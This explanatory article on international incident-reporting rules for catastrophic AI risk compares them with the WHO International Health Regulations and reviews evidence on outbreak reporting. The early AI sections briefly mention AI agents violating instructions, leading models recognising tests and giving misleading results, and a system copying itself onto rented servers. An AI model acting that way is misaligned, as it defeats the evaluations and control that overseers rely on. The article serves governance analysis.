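# International reporting and coordination rules for catastrophic AI risk

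## What would it mean to govern AI risk through international reporting?

International reporting rules for AI would require governments to tell one another, or a common body, about dangerous events involving advanced AI systems soon after they happen. The usual model is the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). No worldwide treaty requires similar reporting from governments for AI, although the European Union and California, among others, have begun to require reports from the companies that build it.

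Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system, through misuse or loss of control, causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. The term excludes other harms people reasonably worry about, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs. Definitions differ in some details. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, emphasises consequences that spread widely and are hard to reverse more than the number of deaths in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

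### How the harm could arise, and why it would travel

An AI model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by explaining the steps, finding mistakes in a procedure and supplying know-how that people otherwise learn in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which one OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at fixing problems in virology protocols. Growing a pathogen also takes equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much these obstacles still hold novices back. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Someone could release a weapon far from where they designed it, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and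 colleagues, 2023) points out, and a contagious one would then spread further.

Large cyberattacks cross borders because everyone runs the same software. The United Nations panel reports that within a few weeks of testing in 2026, new AI models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real code, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and the developers restricted access to these models partly for that purpose. But until a flaw in an operating system is patched, it exposes every hospital that runs that system, in any country.

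Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but its evidence stops in December 2025 and the judgement is now dated. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had cited a growing number of cases in which AI agents, systems that plan and act with tools, violated their instructions. It also cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can finish was doubling every four to seven months. If a system learned to copy itself onto rented servers, each government could switch off only the machines it could reach.

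Theft of model weights is different in kind because the theft itself hurts no one. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model or send the file across a border in seconds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, once developers publish a model's weights, no one can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and they can run the model where nobody is monitoring it. The same would be true of a stolen copy, and the developer might not know who has it.

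This is why reporting proposals emphasize speed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, records the view that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities have spread. If so, a warning is most useful before they spread, which may well be before anyone has been harmed.

### Six links

A report is useful only as part of a series of six steps that any reporting regime has to complete: detect, assess, notify, verify, warn others, and respond. Notification here means formally telling another government or a body about an event within a set time. Verification means that someone other than the reporter checks whether a report is true, or whether a party that reported nothing had nothing to report.

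Suppose a new virus that spreads through the air causes a cluster of severe pneumonia in a port city.

| Link | What has to happen | How the outbreak gets away otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices that the cases belong together | Doctors treat each patient for ordinary pneumonia |
| Assess | Officials judge whether other countries are at risk | The health department puts it down to a bad winter |
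| Notify | The government sends a formal notice in time | The ministry fears for the tourist trade and waits |
| Verify | An outside body checks the notice, or the silence | Rumours reach the body, which cannot confirm them |
| Warn others | The body alerts other governments | Infected passengers land at airports that expect nothing |
| Respond | Governments and hospitals act on the alert | Hospitals abroad have the warning but no tests or spare beds |

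Any one of these failures is enough. Excellent laboratories are no use to the neighbours if the ministry sits on the results.

For AI, the links are the same but different people are responsible for them. Detection falls largely on companies, since they have the records of what their models do. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten real and adapted AI incidents. They found that in some incidents the developer sees the trigger, such as a model helping with a weapon or weights leaving the company's servers, but never sees the damage, because it happens elsewhere. They also found that early gaps affect later steps, so a threshold that depends on data nobody has will never be met.

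Assessment depends on agreement about what counts as an incident. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously, but each law defines it differently. The World Internet Conference requires an actual consequence, such as injury or disruption to infrastructure. This excludes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, although the organization says in its own assessment that countries should arrange to share information about them.

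Verification is probably the hardest part to provide. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. If a company tells a government that a dangerous behaviour has stopped, the government may have no good way to check.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. In a crisis, the people involved might be having crucial conversations for the first time.

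The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' arrangements for handling frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting risk signals, and around 40% had them for responding to incidents and learning from them. The share was about a quarter for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and under 30% for cross-border notification and joint exercises. These figures are rough, published arrangements are a weak guide to what officials would do in an emergency, and the assessment covers all frontier AI risks, including fraud. Still, countries appear least prepared for the steps between spotting a risk and responding to an incident, where one organisation has to tell another.

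### Company duties and state duties

The phrase "incident reporting" covers both a company's duty to report to its own government and a government's separate duty to report to other governments or to a coordination body. A coordination body is an organisation that receives notifications, assesses them and organises a joint response.

Nearly all existing AI law concerns companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The notice generally goes one way, and the law usually requires it. The Forum distinguishes this from information sharing, in which the parties exchange what they agree is useful, often informally. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that the law compels reporting because companies know far more about their own systems than governments do.

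A rule requiring companies to report incidents needs at least a trigger, a deadline and a named recipient, and many existing rules lack one or more of these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 of which recorded no provision for it. The other 27 described provisions that imposed or recommended some duty, and most of these named a body to report to but left the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. In the United States, LawAI concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not cover a 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the reports these laws do require contain very little information. Volunteers still do most of the work of recording AI incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which recommends legal deadlines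 ranging from 24 hours for the most serious events to 15 days for the least serious.

A regime on the health model would need to require companies to report incidents to their governments, and governments to use those reports to notify other states. A government with no duty to notify others could receive a full account of stolen model weights and keep it secret, to protect an investigation or spare a leading domestic company embarrassment. And a government that had promised other states prompt notice might learn of an event from the newspapers if no law required its companies to report it.

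The burden of reporting would also fall very unevenly. Almost all the leading developers are in two countries, so those two governments would hold much of the most important information, and nearly every other state would depend on them to share it. Outbreaks, by contrast, can happen in any country, so under the health rules any country may have to report one or rely on another country's report.

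### Binding rules, promises and limits

A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, and a government or company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and reports that researchers often complain that too many AI initiatives rest on such promises or on broad principles. In practice the difference can be small, because states sometimes breach treaties with few consequences, and a promise may hold well if those who made it gain from keeping it. Mengesha suggests that openness about plans might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitment.

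Rules also differ in what they require, whether or not they are binding. A reporting rule lets a company build what it likes as long as it tells the authorities about certain events, while a limit restricts development itself. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are limits that apply above a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers above the threshold would have to meet safety requirements. Under some proposals, only a shared international laboratory could train models above a second, higher threshold, and a few proposals would ban development altogether above a third.

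The two sometimes overlap. For example, a duty to report a planned training run is formally a reporting rule, but it also gives a government the chance to step in before the run begins.

### Is reporting a sensible place to start?

Part of the argument for beginning with reports is that a state can agree to notify others of dangerous events while keeping its AI industry and its own opinion about how dangerous AI is. Limits require states to agree on that danger, and even people who favour limits disagree widely about it. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposed thresholds at which regulation should begin, which range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

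Reports might also narrow such disagreements by giving governments the same facts. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may no longer have time to act once it exists. Regular reports would give governments some of that evidence sooner. Reporting has supported learning and accountability in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites this as a reason to try it with AI.

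Some indirect experimental evidence supports the value of shared facts. Mengesha cites climate games in which players must pay enough into a common fund to avert a disaster. When players do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Governments facing AI could fail to cooperate for the same reason. But laboratory games are weak evidence of how states behave, and incident reports record past failures, which may reveal little about where the threshold for catastrophe lies.

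The main doubt is that information may change very little without the power to act on it. A body that learns of stolen weights cannot get them back. Someone still has to provide the resources for a response, and Mengesha sees a standard free-rider problem there. Everybody benefits from preparedness, but the burden falls on whoever slows development or keeps capacity in reserve, so each party has reason to let the others go first. A cruder objection is that international forums are talk shops. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* concedes that dialogue alone cannot solve problems, but replies that governments, companies and civil society need trusted channels before they can act together.

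The country figures give the sceptics some support. More than half of the 24 states that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for taking part in international AI forums and standards work, about twice the share with stable arrangements for incident reporting. Governments may be more willing to attend meetings than to share bad news, or they may not have built reporting channels because, so far, hardly anything obliges them to.

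## How do the International Health Regulations work?

The International Health Regulations require a government to tell WHO about any event on its territory that might become an international health emergency, whatever the cause, within 24 hours of assessing it. This duty is legally binding, but WHO cannot punish a government that ignores it.

### From a short list of diseases to any hazard

European states wrote most of the first international rules on epidemics in the mid-nineteenth century. They wanted to keep out cholera, and later plague and yellow fever, as Phelan and Gostin recount in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (2025). In 1951 WHO's members combined these agreements into one set of regulations covering those three diseases plus smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The members dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, when they also gave the rules their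 present name, and removed smallpox in 1981, after its eradication. From then until 2007 the rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Even for those three diseases the system worked badly. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, Baker and Fidler (2006) explain that governments failed to report outbreaks because they feared the political and economic consequences. The rules let WHO use only information that governments supplied. WHO also had no quick way to investigate a risk, and countries had no duty to build the surveillance needed to detect outbreaks. WHO's members asked for a revision in 1995 but adopted one only in May 2005, after the epidemic of SARS, a respiratory disease that the existing rules did not cover.

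The 2005 version took effect in June 2007. It defines "disease" as any illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source, that could significantly harm people. That covers illness caused by a chemical leak or a deliberately released pathogen as well as a natural outbreak. Baker and Fidler thought that replacing a list of diseases with a judgement about risk was possibly the most important advance in the new surveillance rules, because new diseases are usually unexpected and cannot be listed in advance.

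### Bound unless they object

Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification often has to wait for a parliament's approval. WHO's constitution provides a faster route for rules on the international spread of disease. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopts the rules, and WHO's head, the Director-General, formally notifies every member. The rules then bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline.

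Governments had 18 months to reject the original 2005 text, which took effect after 24 months. A 2022 amendment cut those periods to 10 and 12 months for later amendments. The Assembly adopted the most recent changes on 1 June 2024, and the Director-General notified governments on 19 September. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amended text took effect on 19 September 2025. The British government used the ten months for a domestic review and accepted all the changes, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament.

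A state can also refuse only part of the text by making a reservation. If at least a third of the other states object and the state will not withdraw its reservation, the Assembly can vote to reject the reservation as incompatible with the purpose of the rules. None of the text then binds that state until it withdraws the reservation.

The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts this route with the Pandemic Agreement, a separate WHO treaty that cannot take effect until states ratify it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments were still negotiating an annex to that agreement in November 2026 and hoped to finish by May 2027.

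One drawback of this speed is that different versions of the rules now bind different states. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they intend to withdraw the rejection once that happens, so the shorter deadline may have been too short for some governments that agreed with the content. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mostly on grounds of sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had earlier refused the shorter deadlines and so kept the longer ones. This is why *International Health Regulations*, WHO's overview of the rules, lists 182 of 196 states as being under the amended text. The rest are still part of the system, because a state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the version it had already accepted.

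### How a notice reaches WHO

Each country must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point sends WHO urgent messages on the government's behalf, gathers information from hospitals, ports and ministries, and passes WHO's messages back to them. WHO also has contact points that are available at all times. Because these contacts are set up in advance, nobody has to work out whom to call during an outbreak.

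| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on reports of unusual illness or death | Local health workers | Immediately |
| Assess an urgent report | National authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | National focal point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Report a risk abroad that shows up in imported or exported cases or goods | Any other government | 24 hours after receiving evidence, as far as practicable |
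| Answer a request from WHO to verify a report | The government concerned | 24 hours |
| Explain a measure that seriously disrupts travel or trade | The government imposing it | 48 hours after it starts |

The second and third limits add up to three days, counted from when an urgent report reaches national officials, not from the first patient. A district office can therefore hold a report for two weeks without the national government missing a deadline. Baker and Fidler expected timeliness to depend more on local and regional offices than on national ones.

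The first notice may contain little detail, so Article 6 requires the government to keep sending what it learns, including laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. The government should also say what help it needs. If the event falls partly within another organisation's field, WHO must immediately forward the notice to that organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency if radiation is involved.

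### The Annex 2 test

Governments decide what to report using a short flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, called the decision instrument. An event can enter it in three ways, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces these as amended.

Some diseases are on an always-notify list, for which a single case is enough:

- smallpox
- poliomyelitis
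- human influenza caused by a new subtype
- SARS

One case of a disease in a second group obliges the government to work through the four questions below, and the answers determine whether it must notify. This group includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. It also includes diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease.

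Any other event of potential international concern goes through the same questions, even if its cause is unknown. Since the 2024 amendments, the annex has expressly mentioned clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. Phelan and Gostin note that this changes little in law, because such a cluster would probably have gone through the questions anyway and still does not require automatic notice.

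A government must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. Suppose that in the port city from the previous section, eleven adults are admitted to two hospitals with severe pneumonia within nine days, and four die. Laboratories rule out influenza, SARS and the other usual causes. Two of the patients are nurses who had treated earlier cases, and three worked at a terminal with daily ferries to a neighbouring country.

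| Question | What officials consider | The invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Numbers of cases and deaths for that place and time, potential for high impact, need for outside help | Yes. Four of eleven have died, and health workers are among the sick |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, or a disease that is strange for the place, season or population | Yes. Nobody can identify the cause |
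| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to similar events abroad, and anything that could carry the disease over a border | Probably. The nurses' infections suggest that it passes between people, and the ferries are running |
| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | How countries reacted to similar events, exported goods, tourism, questions from foreign officials or media | Unclear |

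Because the first two answers are yes, the government has to notify WHO within 24 hours. It doesn't have to identify the disease or wait for a case abroad first. If the laboratory had instead found a new subtype of influenza in the first patient, that one case would have required notification. If it had traced all eleven infections to legionella bacteria in the cooling tower of a local office block, perhaps only the first answer would be yes, and the government would then have no duty to notify. Under Article 8, it should still keep WHO informed about events that don't meet the test, particularly when it lacks the information to complete the test.

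Under the fourth question, the prospect of restrictions such as a trade ban is a ground for reporting, even though it is also a government's main reason for keeping quiet.

British investigators tested a draft of the instrument on 30 health events from 2003, all important enough to have appeared in the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. Baker and Fidler report that twelve would have required notification, including every event the investigators considered a potential international emergency. This result is encouraging, but the investigators worked from published accounts and faced no consequences for answering yes, whereas a health ministry has to answer while the facts are still emerging. The instrument also doesn't define "serious" or "significant" numerically, so a reluctant ministry has some room to answer no.

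It also produces many notices that do not lead to a declared emergency. Baker and Fidler expected this because the designers chose to catch as many real emergencies as possible and accepted that WHO would not declare an emergency for most notified events.

### When a government says nothing

Suppose the ministry, worried about the ferry trade, sends no notice. Doctors in the port city post about the deaths, and a local newspaper reports them. Under the rules in force before 2007, WHO could have done little with either source. Article 9 now allows WHO to use reports from sources other than the government, such as journalists, scientists and health workers. WHO must assess the report and then ask the government about it before taking any action. It must also share the information with member states, and may keep the source's name confidential only where it can justify doing so.

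WHO can also learn of an outbreak from other governments. If a ferry passenger falls ill after arriving in a neighbouring country, that country should, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of having the evidence. An outbreak that one government hides may therefore still be reported if an infected person travels abroad.

WHO can ask a government for verification whether or not the government has reported an event. The government then has 24 hours to reply and supply whatever public health information is available. In the Regulations, "verification" means the government's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory, and no outside body has to check it. WHO must offer to help assess the risk and can offer to send experts, but the government may decline, and WHO has no right to enter the country to investigate.

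The one consequence of a refusal is that WHO should share what it knows with other states if the risk is large enough, while continuing to press its offer. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do this. Phelan and Gostin read the change to "should" as actively encouraging WHO to share the information without legally requiring it.

The rules on sharing information are a compromise between encouraging governments to report and keeping other countries informed. Article 11 requires WHO to send all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But without a government's consent, WHO may not make what that government has reported about itself generally available to other states unless at least one of several conditions is met, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, evidence that the affected country cannot contain the disease,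 or a need for immediate control measures at borders. WHO must also consult the government before releasing anything. A government may report more readily if it knows that its first, uncertain report will not immediately become public, but other countries may then have to wait for details they would have liked on the first day.

### Who declares an emergency

Only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. An outbreak that is certain to stay within one country therefore does not qualify, however severe it is.

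In the case of the port city, the Director-General would first consult the government. If the two agree that a PHEIC is under way, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what countries should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General picks the members, who should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. That country can present its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed to do so.

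The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The Director-General must first weigh the committee's advice, the information from the affected country, the Annex 2 instrument, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade. The country's government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. It is unusual for the head of an international body to be able to overrule a member state in this way.

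After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding. They may advise countries to screen departing travellers, trace contacts, quarantine people or inspect cargo, or they may advise no special measures. They expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration.

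Governments do not have to follow WHO's temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". The Regulations also affirm that states have a sovereign right to make their own health laws. WHO serves as a secretariat under the rules and cannot compel countries to act, according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. In effect, governments have promised in advance to share information, but they still make their own decisions about their borders and hospitals.

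### Limits on travel and trade measures

The Regulations have always aimed both to stop disease from spreading and to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. The second aim protects the country that reports an outbreak. If every notice brought an instant trade ban, few governments would send one. Phelan and Gostin describe travel restrictions as an incentive to delay reporting new outbreaks.

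Article 43 allows countries to go further than WHO advises, but the extra measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence of a risk. They must also be no more restrictive of travel and trade, or intrusive to people, than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. A government that closes its port to ships from the affected city, or otherwise refuses or delays people or goods for more than 24 hours, generally has to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. It must review the measure within three months.

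The recommendations do have some legal weight here, because a government has to send WHO the 48-hour explanation only if it goes beyond them. If its reasons are poor, WHO can only ask it to reconsider. A country that suffers from the measure may request consultations, which the Director-General may help to arrange since the 2024 amendments, but the other country does not have to lift the ban while they talk. Phelan and Gostin count travel restrictions, and their effect on timely notification, among the main gaps that the amendments left open.

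### Capacity, disputes and penalties

A duty to report within 24 hours does little good in a country where no laboratory can test a sample, so the 2005 revision required every government to build core capacities. Local staff must be able to notice more illness or death than normal and report it. Regional offices, where they exist, must be able to confirm reports and pass on urgent ones. The national government must be able to assess those reports, send specialists, analyse samples and run an emergency plan around the clock. Designated ports and airports must meet separate requirements.

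Governments had until June 2012 to meet these requirements, with possible extensions to 2016, and mostly had to pay for the work themselves. WHO must help countries that ask, and governments must assist one another "to the extent possible", but Baker and Fidler pointed out that WHO was given no funds for this duty.

If two states disagree about what the rules require, Article 56 requires them to try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. They can agree to refer it to the Director-General, and can go to binding arbitration only if both have accepted it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, which is made up of WHO's member states.

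The regulations impose no fine, suspension or other penalty for failing to report. A government that doesn't report an outbreak risks being exposed and losing some trust, since WHO can learn of the outbreak from other sources and tell other countries. These consequences may be considerable, but they depend on someone finding out.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members proposed more than 300 changes after COVID-19 and adopted a much smaller set. The duty to notify stayed essentially as it was. The best-known addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

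- it is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is overwhelming health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to act before hospitals fill up. The procedure is the same as for a PHEIC, and Phelan and Gostin find that the new label brings no separate powers. Its value is as a signal, since some governments delayed their response early in the COVID-19 pandemic until WHO used the word "pandemic", which then had no standing in the rules. Members rejected a proposal for a lower level of alert for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need WHO's advice, so there is no official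 alert below a PHEIC.

Another change requires each country to name a national authority to coordinate how its government carries out the Regulations, since the focal point's job has only been to communicate.

The amendments also created a committee of all the member states to help put the Regulations into practice. Phelan and Gostin call it the Regulations' first mechanism for government compliance, but Article 54 bis makes it "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and requires it to work in a non-punitive way. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger mechanism. The committee must meet at least every two years, and it adopts its working rules by consensus, so a single state can delay them. WHO called the first meeting for the end of August 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, warned that the draft working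 rules could weaken the states' oversight of how the Regulations are carried out.

The remaining changes deal mostly with what poorer countries get in return for taking part. The Regulations now include equity and solidarity among their principles. During an emergency, WHO must work to remove barriers to getting vaccines, tests, medicines and other health products, and governments must help on request, as far as their laws and resources allow. Developing countries had asked for a new fund to pay for surveillance and response. They instead got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is to study what countries need, point them to existing funding and encourage voluntary contributions.

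## Have the health rules made countries report sooner and respond better?

Doctors and officials now discover outbreaks sooner than they did in the 1990s, and governments announce them sooner, but it is much less clear that the 2005 revision of the health rules caused this. The record on response is worse. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic and at the start of COVID-19, governments around the world were warned, but many did little for weeks.

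### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

The longest series of measurements comes from Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. They looked for three dates for each of 347 outbreaks listed in Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public bulletin: when the first patient fell ill or sought care, when somebody recognised the outbreak, and when somebody first told the public. The median delay was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report, and 49 days to publication in WHO's bulletin. In Africa, where more than half of the outbreaks began, the median time to discovery was 27 days, compared with 5 days in the Western Pacific.

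Kluberg and colleagues compare the periods before and after the revised rules took effect on 15 June 2007, using hazard ratios instead of medians. The hazard is the chance that a still-undiscovered outbreak will be discovered on a given day. That chance was 84% higher after the rules took effect (a ratio of 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 2.35). They mistakenly call this an 84% reduction in delay. If the daily chance stays the same throughout an outbreak, a ratio of 1.84 shortens the typical delay by about 46%.

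For public communication the ratio was 1.18, with an interval (0.93 to 1.49) compatible with no change. The clear improvement was therefore in noticing outbreaks, whereas the central duty in the Regulations is to tell others about them. Public communication is an imperfect measure of that duty, because a government can notify WHO in confidence before it tells the public. Very long delays did become rarer, with the average number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to reach the public falling from 2.4 a year until 2007 to 0.75 a year afterwards.

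Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, examined whether governments or nongovernmental sources reported outbreaks first. They split 266 outbreaks into those before and after 12 March 2003, the day WHO issued its global alert about SARS. Timothy Brewer, one of the researchers, gives figures for outbreak discovery from a related study in *Outbreak detection gets faster*, an article in The Hospitalist.

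| Median delay from an outbreak's start | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To public news, when a government source came first | 39.5 days (before the SARS alert) | 29 days (after it) | Mondor and colleagues |
| To public news, when an informal source came first | 29 days (before the SARS alert) | 21.5 days (after it) | Mondor and colleagues |
| To discovery, whoever made it | 30 days (1996) | 14 days (2008) | The Hospitalist |

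Over the whole period, the delay for government sources shrank by about 6% a year, a statistically significant trend. The trend for informal sources was weaker and could be due to chance. Governments got faster, but most of the years in this comparison came before the new rules.

### Did the rules cause it?

A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the revised rules made countries report sooner or respond better, because they bound nearly every country at the same time, leaving no comparison group. The spread of the internet, better software for scanning the news, and the fear SARS had caused in health ministries across Asia may also have made a difference in those years. The mix of outbreaks also changes, so a year with few African outbreaks can look like a year of faster detection.

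Kluberg and colleagues checked their result by moving the dividing line between the earlier and later periods to June of other years. The improvement in discovery was largest with the line at 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Governments adopted the revision in May 2005 and may have started preparing then, which could explain the timing. But a steady improvement from any cause would also produce a difference wherever one drew the line.

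The choice of outbreaks may make the progress look smaller than it was. An outbreak had to appear in WHO's bulletin to count, and under the old rules WHO did not publish an outbreak until the government confirmed it. Outbreaks that governments hid are therefore missing, and probably more are missing from the early years.

*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) avoids part of the problem by comparing countries with one another. It counts bulletins for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and uses United Nations votes to measure each country's political distance from the United States. After the revision, reports from distant countries rose relative to reports from close ones. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference. Ge argues that governments at odds with the United States and its allies expect harsher border restrictions from them, and so used to gain more by not reporting. In this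 account, that advantage shrank once WHO could publish without their consent.

This is better evidence than a simple trend because it points to one specific power that may have changed behaviour. But a count of bulletins does not measure speed. A higher count could also reflect WHO publishing more on its own initiative, though the result held when Ge removed the bulletins that showed no sign of government cooperation. Meier (2026), in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations*, calls for more studies of how governments carry out the rules, which seems fair given how few there have been in almost two decades.

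### A four-day gap that is easy to misread

Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, compared the dates of WHO's bulletins with those of posts about the same events on ProMED-mail, a network that publishes reports from individuals and the press without waiting for official clearance. Across 322 pairs from 2003 to mid-2009, ProMED-mail was ahead by 4.09 days on average, though individual posts ranged from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. The gap fell sharply between 2003 and 2004, straight after SARS and before governments adopted the revision.

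The gap between unofficial and official reports was longer in more open countries. The odds of a gap of more than three days were about ten times as high in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "free" as in those it rates "not free". The estimate is very imprecise (the interval runs from 1.7 to 65), but the direction makes sense. Local papers in a country with a free press report an outbreak at once, and the official notice follows after several offices have cleared it. If the government controls the press, ProMED-mail may receive no report until WHO does, so the gap is short even when both learn of the outbreak months late. Tsai and colleagues warn that their measure does not capture the delay from an outbreak's start. A short gap is therefore poor evidence that a government is being candid.

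### Bans and rewards

According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments that failed to report outbreaks under the old rules defended themselves by pointing to the costly reactions other countries had faced after reporting. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of reporting times from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that governments' unwillingness to report causes delays, not just weak surveillance. If so, paying for more laboratories will fix only part of the delay.

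Meningitis reporting in Africa is an unusual test, because both the penalty and the reward for reporting changed. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with the disease. In 1996 WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries reporting epidemics. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) followed 54 African countries through both changes. After the Saudi rule, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting any meningitis each year, relative to the earlier trend. The trend reversed once the vaccine scheme began, with about 6% more countries reporting each year.

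Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar swings. Meningitis reports also fell most steeply outside the region where the disease is common, in the countries that could most plausibly claim to have no cases. When Laxminarayan and colleagues use measles as the baseline, the fall is only weakly significant, while the later rise remains robust. They caution that an observational study cannot prove cause. The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is still a little stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it, but the Regulations offer few rewards.

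### SARS and a warning WHO could not use

Three outbreaks put different links of the chain under strain.

| | SARS | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | November 2002 | December 2013 | Early December 2019 |
| WHO publishes its first notice | 11 February 2003 | 23 March 2014 | 5 January 2020 |
| WHO raises its main alarm | 12 March 2003 (global alert) | 8 August 2014 (PHEIC) | 30 January 2020 (PHEIC) |
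| Where the chain was weakest | Notification | Detection, then the decision to raise the alarm | Response |

Detection was not the main problem with SARS, which came before the revision. Ge recounts that on 27 November 2002 a Canadian system that scans news sites alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government about it, but the government dismissed the request. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong newspapers reported an epidemic, and the government confirmed an outbreak but said it was under control. More than 300 people in China already had the disease, according to Kluberg and colleagues.

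The old rules did not require China to report SARS, because they did not cover new diseases. WHO issued its global alert 15 weeks after the first signal, once hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi had fallen ill. China refused an on-site investigation, so WHO was unsure how fast the disease was spreading. By TIME's count, more than 8,000 people caught SARS and nearly 800 died.

According to Ge, this was the first time WHO published outbreak information against a government's wishes. The 2005 revision gave WHO a legal basis to do so again.

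### Why the Ebola alarm came late

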